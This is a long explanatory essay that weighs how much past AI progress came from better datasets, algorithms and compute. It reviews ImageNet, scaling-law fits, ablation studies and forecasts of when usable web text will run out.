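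A larger problem is that the list leaves out compute. If the amount of calculation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about 500-fold in 18 years, so an 18-year-old algorithm may have been impractical until chips got faster. This is almost certainly what happened in chess. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) attributes Deep Blue's win to massive search on special hardware and notes that learning played little part. Yet removing chess from the list would strengthen the result, with average ages of 19 years for the algorithms and 2 for the datasets. Comparing dates can't show whether a dataset contributed to a breakthrough.

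ImageNet is a better case for the claim that data came first, because the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li did not build it for an existing neural network. Li arrived at Princeton in January 2007, and *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) traces the project to connections like hers with the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had the office next door. Neural networks were out of fashion, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told Li she had taken her idea "way too far". Online workers helped to label more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. When the team presented ImageNet in 2009, many researchers doubted that more data would lead to better algorithms, according to an account that Deep Dojo quotes.

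The breakthrough came three years later, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet competition and won by 10.8 percentage points. The other teams had the same 1.2 million training images, so the data cannot explain the margin. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics chips, which Nvidia had only recently made usable for general calculation. On hardware a hundred times slower, the same training would have taken about a year and a half.

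AlexNet also needed ImageNet, because a network that large can memorise a small collection of images. Sun and colleagues therefore credit the labelled data and the graphics chips together. But AlexNet's design came after both, and ImageNet looks like the newest of the three only if the algorithm is dated from the first convolutional networks of the 1980s. Progress on the same images also continued afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimate that better algorithms for ImageNet had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

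### New sources of data for language models

In 2025 the AI researcher Jack Morris made a similar argument about the advances that led to today's language models. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, he lists four and says that each was the first large-scale use of a new source of data:

| Advance | New source of data | Did the source already exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, 2012 | ImageNet | Only since 2009 |
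| Transformer language models, from 2017 | Text from the web | Yes, in large amounts |
| Learning from human feedback, 2022 | People's judgements of a model's answers | No, developers had to collect them |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers | Yes, for decades |

Morris says the underlying methods were already known in the 1990s or earlier. He therefore expects the next large advance to come from another untapped source of data, perhaps video or robots, rather than from a new kind of network.

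The last column of the table, which is not part of his essay, shows the problem with his argument. Compilers were available before 2024, but language models could not yet solve enough problems for a checking program to have some successes to reward, and developers had not yet found training methods that worked on these models. Web text was also available early. Banko and Brill estimated in 2001 that hundreds of billions of words were readily available online, and DeepMind's Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens twenty years later. Google's translation system of 2005 used 1.8 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla did in 2022. Much of the early web was poor text, and Google's collection was not public, but the amount of text was clearly not the main obstacle.

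Morris himself writes that Transformers "unlocked" the web. The LSTM, an older type of language network, reads a passage one word at a time, so a graphics chip with thousands of processors spends much of its time idle. A Transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which made it practical to train on far more text. In this case, a change to the algorithm increased the amount of usable data.

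Morris's best reply is that some other algorithm would have done the job. Researchers spent about a year trying hundreds of changes to a different design, a state-space model, until it roughly matched the Transformer-based BERT on the same data. If several designs work equally well, no single one is scarce, even though developers need one of them. This is a reasonable point about the Transformer, but not about algorithms in general, and the year of adjustments suggests that good algorithms take work to develop. Morris also infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. Two designs reaching the same score is weak evidence for that, especially when researchers were adjusting the second to match the first.

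Wissner-Gross wrote in 2016 that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions at a human level, pass standardised exams or pass the Turing test within a few years, if developers had the right datasets. He was right to expect some of these abilities soon. Language models learned to write at length and pass exams within about seven years, but they used a design from 2017 and far more compute than anyone used in 2016, so data was not all that was missing.

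### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a different conclusion from some of the same history. He says that researchers in areas such as chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly build their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helps at first but then stops helping, and eventually a general method that can use much more compute overtakes those programs. He thinks the two methods that can keep using more compute are learning and search, which tries out many possibilities.

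Sutton and Wissner-Gross explain the early success of speech recognition differently. Both mention hidden Markov models, but Wissner-Gross emphasises the new recordings, while Sutton emphasises the statistical approach and the computation behind it. Sutton agrees with those who put algorithms first that algorithms matter, but he judges them by how well they use extra compute instead of by how much insight they contain. He advises relying on the input that keeps getting cheaper, as Newcomen's engine relied on cheap coal. So compute can drive most of the progress while being the least scarce of the three inputs.

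The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that people have only moved their knowledge elsewhere. Engineers design the network for the problem, for example by building in convolution, and other people put their knowledge into the labels of huge training sets. Brooks calls this "sleight of hand" and wants to count the total cost of a system, including human work and electricity. This is a good objection to Sutton's strongest claims, though Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems keep. Brooks also expected slower improvement in chips to limit the approach. Developers have instead kept increasing training compute, mostly by spending more, so his point about cost has held up better than his forecast.

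By 2025 Sutton was treating data as a limit too. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. They want AI systems to produce new data by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more while a proof-checking system tested its work. This thousandfold increase required mainly compute, but it also depended on an automatic way to check each step, which most subjects lack. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurable results instead, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, but such results arrive slowly and have many causes.

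In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models partly fit his lesson, because they use massive compute, and partly break it, because they take in so much human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In an answer that StationLM quotes, Patel takes up Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels and points out that burning a fuel that would run out did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Human text could likewise give models a starting point from which to learn by practice, and developers have followed this route so far. Sutton replies that people could always start from human knowledge and always ended up stuck in the weaker approach, but this again relies on a few past cases.

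### Scarce or merely neglected

The dataset was newer than the algorithm in all six of Wissner-Gross's cases. If each order were equally likely, this would happen by chance once in 64 times. But that calculation assumes he chose the cases by a rule that someone else could apply, without knowing how they would turn out. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* takes a more systematic approach to a different subject. It reconstructs the histories of 113 families of algorithms that textbooks treat as important, whether or not they had improved much.

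A similar study of AI would need to include datasets that led to no breakthrough, such as the 100 million photographs that did not further improve small networks. It would also need breakthroughs that came without a new dataset, such as AlphaZero's mastery of Go, a game whose rules are more than two thousand years old. Even with a complete list, the order in which datasets and breakthroughs arrived would show at most what was missing just before each advance, not how much more of that input would help today.

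An input can also arrive last because few people tried to supply it. Wissner-Gross observes that funding and careers in AI have favoured new algorithms over new datasets. In Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros similarly says that the famous face detection method of 2001 succeeded because its training data included pictures without faces, and that researchers prefer to credit their own cleverness. Pictures without faces were never hard to find. ImageNet took far more work, but it too was possible before most of the field thought it worthwhile. The early record is therefore good evidence that researchers undervalued data. Developers now spend heavily on it, so the easy opportunities that Li and others found are probably much rarer.

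## How much past progress came from data and how much from algorithms

A list of breakthroughs can suggest that researchers neglected data, but it can't show how much their models improved because of data. To measure that, some researchers have fitted formulas to the results of hundreds of published models, and others have trained models with old and new methods side by side.

### Statistical fits to published models

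In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) compared image recognition models that other researchers had tested on ImageNet. Their formula predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, the number of images it trained on and its year of publication. When a newer model is more accurate than an older one with the same compute and number of images, they attribute the difference to the year of publication and call it algorithmic progress.

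A better algorithm can make each unit of compute or each image more useful, and the formula estimates the two effects separately. The usefulness of each unit of compute doubled every nine months, as mentioned in the previous section (95% range 4 to 25 months), which means it grew about 2.5 times a year. Each image became about 38% more useful a year, but the range runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 134%, so better algorithms may not have reduced the need for data.

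The study also divides the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors can be counted. ResNeXt-101, a later network than AlexNet, trained on the same number of images, and the study attributes 71% of the improvement between the two to algorithms and 29% to compute. For the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger Transformer for images, it attributes a little over 40% each to algorithms and compute, and 15% to the larger number of training images.

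Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula and let parameters and tokens become more effective over time:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(T e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time in years since a reference date, and $a$ and $b$ are the yearly rates of improvement. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Extrapolating from several versions of the formula, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounted for nearly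 60% of the combined gain. They caution that no comparison in their data shows an algorithmic gain of even 10,000 times.

In language, unlike in images, most of the efficiency gains from algorithms seemed to come from better use of data. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, better use of data accounts for 17% of the improvement and better use of parameters for 2%, with larger models and more text accounting for the rest. Anson Ho, the lead researcher, writes in his 2026 synthesis for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the split between data and parameters, while the overall rate of algorithmic progress is more stable.

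### Why better data looked like better algorithms

These formulas include the quantity of data but not its quality. Suppose a developer trains a model on a trillion tokens of raw web text and, a year later, trains an identical model on a trillion tokens selected by a good filter. The second model reaches a lower loss. Since both models have the same number of parameters and training tokens, the only variable in the formula that can account for the improvement is the year of training, so the estimate of "algorithmic progress" rises.

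Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that compute doesn't explain, so it includes the effect of anything else the formula leaves out. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish gains from better text from gains made by using text better. Economists face the same problem when they measure productivity as the growth left after accounting for capital and labour.

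The contributions of data and algorithms are easier to separate in the early ImageNet results, where AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 were trained on the same public images, than in language models, whose developers kept changing the training text.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that developers decide how much data to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are. Suppose one company's algorithm is so good that its model beats a rival's while using much less data, so the company doesn't collect more. Comparing the two models would suggest that data hardly matters. A formula fitted to many such cases would underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much progress to the passage of time.

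The size of the error could be very large. The estimated yearly gain in data efficiency is a ratio:

$$\text{rate of progress} = \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta}$$

The numerator measures how quickly the data term shrinks with time, and $\beta$ measures how quickly it shrinks with more data. Ho and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at about 0.04. Hoffmann and colleagues, who held the algorithm fixed and varied the data, found about 0.37. Using 0.37 makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to compute as a whole, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

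Whitfill presents this as a first pass, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low value to the sizes of the models in their dataset. The bias could also go the other way if the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data. In a simulation where true progress was 45% a year, the fit gave 93% when better algorithms were paired with less data and 16.5% when they were paired with more. Whitfill would prefer to solve this with experiments in which researchers, not companies, decide how much compute each algorithm gets.

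### Newer fits find faster progress but still mix the two inputs

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, address part of Whitfill's objection by allowing each major developer its own level of efficiency. They used the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or a factor of roughly 3.5 per year.

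The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A single efficiency figure for each company therefore can't remove all the bias. Such a figure doesn't separate data from algorithms either, because Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets as part of a company's "secret sauce".

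Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the leading models at the start and end of the period, and it explains 80–90% of the performance of the best-scoring models. But the study calculates compute as $6NT$, so training on more text also raises the compute figure. Some of the progress attributed to compute therefore came from using more data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score. It assumes that the score rises by $k$ for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and that better software raises it by a further $\Delta b$ a year. The yearly saving in compute is then

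$$e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The weak point of this estimate is $k$, which comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of about 4× a year, using the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. As in Whitfill's example, a small error in estimating how much compute helps leads to a large error in estimating how much everything else helps.

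The prices that developers charge for using their models give another estimate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of difficult science questions has fallen by a factor of 3.22 a year among open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The paper pools this with the estimates from ImageNet and language model training because the rates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, argues that the agreement is accidental. It says small models have become cheaper mainly because developers distil ever better large models into them, which doesn't make the large ones cheaper to train. This seems right, so the several estimates near 3 support one another less than they seem to.

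### Improvements that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual changes. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The savings from the modern components were surprisingly small. The AdamW optimiser cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older method, a newer way of marking word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the calculation inside each artificial neuron) by 1.17.

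Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but a direct comparison of the LSTM with the modern Transformer found a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old and new parts don't fit together well, much as a Ford Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in the original, so testing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributes. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain was only about 76-fold.

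They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the gap between them widened. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, the loss at compute $C$ is

$$\text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad \text{early Transformer: } 74.9\,C^{-0.089}$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute $C$:

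$$\text{gain}(C) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\,C^{0.089}\right)^{1/0.067}$$

This gives a gain of about 14 at $10^{16}$ FLOP and about 1,400 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. The improvement is scale-dependent because the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

The other scale-dependent change was the move to Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. The earlier rule, which Gopher's developers followed, did little harm in small models but wasted more and more compute in large ones. With both changes, the paper's total for 2023 is 3,360 times. Gains multiply, so a fair division uses logarithms:

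| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the total. Neither improved the data itself, although rebalancing meant training on more of it.

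The 352 figure is an extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million parameters and, by the $6NT$ rule, took about $10^{17}$ FLOP to train, roughly 100,000 times less than the 2023 level. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in each case, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the total.

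If the result holds, most of the steady "algorithmic progress" in the earlier fits did not come from a stream of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which nobody improves the Transformer after 2018, but its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025 because developers use more compute. A statistical fit would show algorithmic progress of almost 40% a year.

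The choice of baseline can even determine whether any progress appears. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more and more compute. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers.

Scale dependence also affects who benefits. Lawrence hoped for an algorithm that would help people with little data, but the Transformer most helped developers with plenty of compute, who in practice also had plenty of text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone limited to $10^{16}$ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms.

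A forum comment written largely with Claude, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the study tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. One omission is Muon, an optimiser that the comment credits with a twofold gain. One of the researchers replied that they were only trying to explain progress up to 2023, and that many of the listed methods came later. That answers the objection for the period they studied, but the 88% figure is weak evidence about progress since then.

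Even within that period, the estimate for mixture-of-experts designs may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20 times at $10^{20}$, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. If they are right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88%.

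Data is the more important omission here. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, because losses on different bodies of text aren't comparable. They found estimates of gains up to threefold in the literature, but judged them too uncertain and left them out of the 3,360. Data may therefore have contributed more than the 12% attributed to "all other changes".

### The case for data, and a way to test it

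In August 2025, before Gundlach and colleagues published, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data. Millidge's main example was Meta's language model Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. The two had practically the same architecture and were trained in practically the same way, but Qwen3 was far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions like those in the tests.

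Qwen3 was better at what developers measure, but Millidge suspected that Llama 2 contained more information about things like obscure forum posts from 2008. Choosing data to suit the tests is valuable when the tests represent useful work, but it can make progress look more general than it is. Millidge also described the argument as based on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed checking it by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, always with the same compute, to see which change helped more.

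Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They took seven public model recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. The oldest were GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data. The newest were the recipe for OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection of web text. They trained small models with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

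At $10^{19}$ FLOP, moving from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge, at least for small models in the first stage of training. But the size of the data gain depends on the tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, medical papers and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests mostly consist of questions in ordinary English prose, so much of what The Pile added was of little use.

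### Why 12.0 and 3.7 did not make 44

If the two gains were independent savings, changing both the data and the recipe would save $12.0 \times 3.7 = 44$ times. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which over six years is

$$1.57^6 \approx 15$$

Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 a year compounds to between 11 and 20, so the kind of random variation they measured probably doesn't explain the difference.

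Assuming that all three figures refer to the same budget, the contribution of each change depends heavily on which comes first:

| | Gain if it comes first | Gain if it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 15 / 3.7 = 4.1 |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 15 / 12.0 = 1.25 |

Once a developer has the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe saves only another 20% of the compute. The gains of "12 times from data" and "3.7 times from models" therefore overlap, and multiplying them would overstate the joint gain. Averaging over the two orders in which the data and recipe can be added, on a logarithmic scale, attributes 72% of the joint gain to data and 28% to the recipe.

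One likely explanation is that the gains overlap. A cleaner corpus and a more stable training recipe may prevent the same errors, so whichever is added second has less to fix. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among algorithmic changes alone, where the combined gain was about a third of the product of the individual gains.

Patel and Han themselves concluded that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the combined improvement could still fall far short of the sum of its parts when measured in compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times more compute raises the score by 4 points. A shortfall of just 2 points would then equal a factor of about three in compute. The 12% of variation that the simple sum doesn't explain could include a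 gap of that size, although some of it is noise, since they ran each of the 49 combinations only once for that comparison.

The comparison may also have been unfair to some recipes. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and say their error bars understate the uncertainty about the recipes. The newest recipe comes from a project whose main models were far larger than Patel and Han's, so some of its features had little effect in this experiment.

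### What a small experiment leaves out

A budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP is about 200,000 times smaller than the one used for the largest K2-Horizon model. Patel and Han give reasons to expect both results to change with scale.

The gain from better data may shrink as models grow. A small model can store little, so its developers must choose its training text carefully. A large model can take in mediocre text without much harm, and strict filtering would leave it so little text that it would have to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study that found the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. This would be the opposite of the Transformer, whose benefit grows with scale.

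The gain from better training recipes may grow with scale, because much of the work on them went into making large runs possible. As networks and computer clusters grow, memory runs out and training can become unstable. Methods that prevent these problems save little in a small run that would have worked without them. Patel and Han compare the result to a container ship, which may be no faster than a sailboat but can carry far more. Measuring compute efficiency at small scale therefore misses the benefit of being able to train larger models.

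The experiment also left out expert-written examples and synthetic text, which are among the most important kinds of new data. Most of its collections were different selections from the same web crawls, so its data gain comes almost entirely from better selection of existing text.

Differences between larger models are hard to attribute to data or algorithms without a controlled experiment. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, Gopher, a model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in Gopher's published algorithm obviously explains the difference. A reply in the same discussion suggests books as the explanation, because Gopher's corpus held 2.1 terabytes of them, about twenty times as much as The Pile, which the other two used. Better tuning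 at DeepMind could also explain the result, and nobody has trained a model with Gopher's recipe on The Pile to check.

Another rough check comes from nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

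$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

The factors are cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better use of the chips and better data. Their sizes are guesses, chosen to fit a known total. On these guesses, data is the largest single factor, but better algorithms and better use of the chips together give a 12.5-fold saving, somewhat more than data does.

### Which results conflict

The studies' estimates of software progress differ partly because they measure different things:

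| Study | Measure of performance | Does the gain include better data? | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | Only in part | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | Yes | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text, extrapolated to 2023 compute | No | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Yes | About 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests combined | Yes | 6 |
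| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests, small models | Yes, but only selection | 1.57 |

The 88% from Gundlach and colleagues is compatible with the threefold advantage for data in Patel and Han's experiment, because the experiment excluded both of the changes that make up the 88%. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the largest gain in the earlier study had happened before their period began. They also looked for the best model size for every combination of recipe and data, which removed any gain from rebalancing. Data was ahead among the later, smaller changes that remained.

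The measures of performance differ too. Filtering training data to favour educational pages can make a model much better at exam questions without improving its predictions of ordinary web text. Exam scores would then show a large gain from data, but a study that measures only loss would miss it.

The studies disagree about how much better data is worth at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although its researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. Combining a threefold gain from data with the 3,360 would give data about 12% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and a twelvefold gain would give it 23%. These estimates are rough because they mix different measures, but in both, the move to Transformers still accounts for more than half of the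 total. Repeating Patel and Han's experiment with a thousand times more compute would help settle the disagreement, but nobody has published such a test.

Researchers also disagree about the overall rate. Whitfill's correction would make progress far slower than Ho and colleagues estimated from the same models, while Anson Ho's best guess has since risen to about tenfold a year. In the synthesis for Epoch AI, Ho admits that such a high rate is hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models whose designs are not that different. Ho thinks that better data explains most of the gain and scale-dependent changes explain much of the rest, but isn't convinced that together they account for all of it.

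One of Ho's observations favours data for the most recent period. Models kept improving over the year before the synthesis without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms explain this less well than better data does, because their savings grow only when developers train with more compute. New algorithms could also explain it, especially in reinforcement learning, where better methods and better tasks usually arrive together.

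The studies cover this later stage of training least well. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment didn't include. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training method often improved results as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that the first reasoning models gained about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Companies publish too little about the compute they use at this stage for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate of progress. No public experiment has yet compared every combination of old and new reinforcement learning methods with old and new tasks.

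## Whether training data is running out, and whether better algorithms can stretch it

Much of the measured gain from better data came from picking out the best text in existing web crawls. Developers can do that only while good text is left, and Epoch AI has tried to forecast when it will run out.

### How much text there is, and how fast models use it

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the public web holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text. Their 90% range runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the number of pages in Google's index:

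$$250 \text{ billion pages} \times \frac{7{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{4 \text{ bytes per token}} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion. Much of this text is low quality, so Villalobos and colleagues kept only 10% to 40% of it. They then counted training on the same text several times as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. As a rough check, keeping a quarter and multiplying by 2.5 gives about 320 trillion.

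The largest known training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and the trend was growth of 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion after

$$\frac{\ln(300/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}$$

This matches the median forecast of 2028, which has an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheap to run. With five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the date moves to 2027, and with a hundred times, it would have been 2025.

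New sources of text do little to delay the date when data runs out, because use grows exponentially. Doubling the stock delays it by about nine and a half months. This is a problem for Ferguson and Levin, who expect higher prices to open up harder-to-reach sources, as they did for oil. Private messages and closed social media could bring the total to three quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the date by only a year and a half. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

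Ferguson and Levin are more convincing when they distrust forecasts that data will run out. In 2022 the same Epoch AI team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Training on the same text several times raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. As with oil, the forecasters had dismissed material that others learned to use.

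The 2028 forecast has held up so far, though the evidence is indirect because the leading American companies don't publish the size of their training sets. Among open models, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Growth in training compute also points to 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run of about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to exhaust the stock. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used a hundredth of that. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach that size 2.9 years after Grok 4.

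Meanwhile, the stock of training data grows by perhaps 0 to 10% a year, and people write a shrinking share of new text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

Progress would continue for a while after new text ran out. A developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could keep enlarging the model, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. By then, more text of the same kind might not add much. In the refitted scaling formula, the part of the loss that comes from finite data is 0.075 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.011 for 300 trillion, although nobody has tested the formula at that scale.

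A shortage of text can also slow progress before the text runs out. Forethought thinks that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality web text, but that reinforcement learning made up for the shortage. Bengio and colleagues still list a data shortage as one possible cause of a slowdown or plateau by 2030.

### Sutskever's fossil fuel

Ilya Sutskever, co-designer of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known statement that text is running out. In a December 2024 talk, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he pointed out that compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI", said it had peaked, and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end.

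The comparison with coal fits how the text came about, since people took decades to write it and can't quickly produce as much again. It fits training less well, because training doesn't use the text up. Developers run out only of text that their models have not yet seen, and how much this matters depends on how much a model can still learn from training on the same text again. Pretraining has also not ended so far, and it still took most of the compute for K2-Horizon in 2026.

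Sutskever has since emphasized better algorithms. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. The Decoder (2025) reports that he wants models to learn more efficiently, as people do. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that something important will still be missing. His company, Safe Superintelligence, says little about its methods. In July 2026, The Insider, a Russian news site, quoted him as saying that the company works on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

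This is close to what Lawrence wanted in 2016, but Sutskever doesn't expect to do it cheaply. The same news story reports an investment by Nvidia, said to be worth several billion dollars, that should let his company increase its compute tenfold within a year.

### Training on the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much a model learns from repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much. If $U$ is the number of different tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

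$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right], \qquad R^{*} \approx 15.4$$

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. Forty passes take forty times the compute of one pass but are worth only about fifteen times as much text. This is why Villalobos and colleagues limited the gain from repetition to a factor of five, well below the theoretical maximum.

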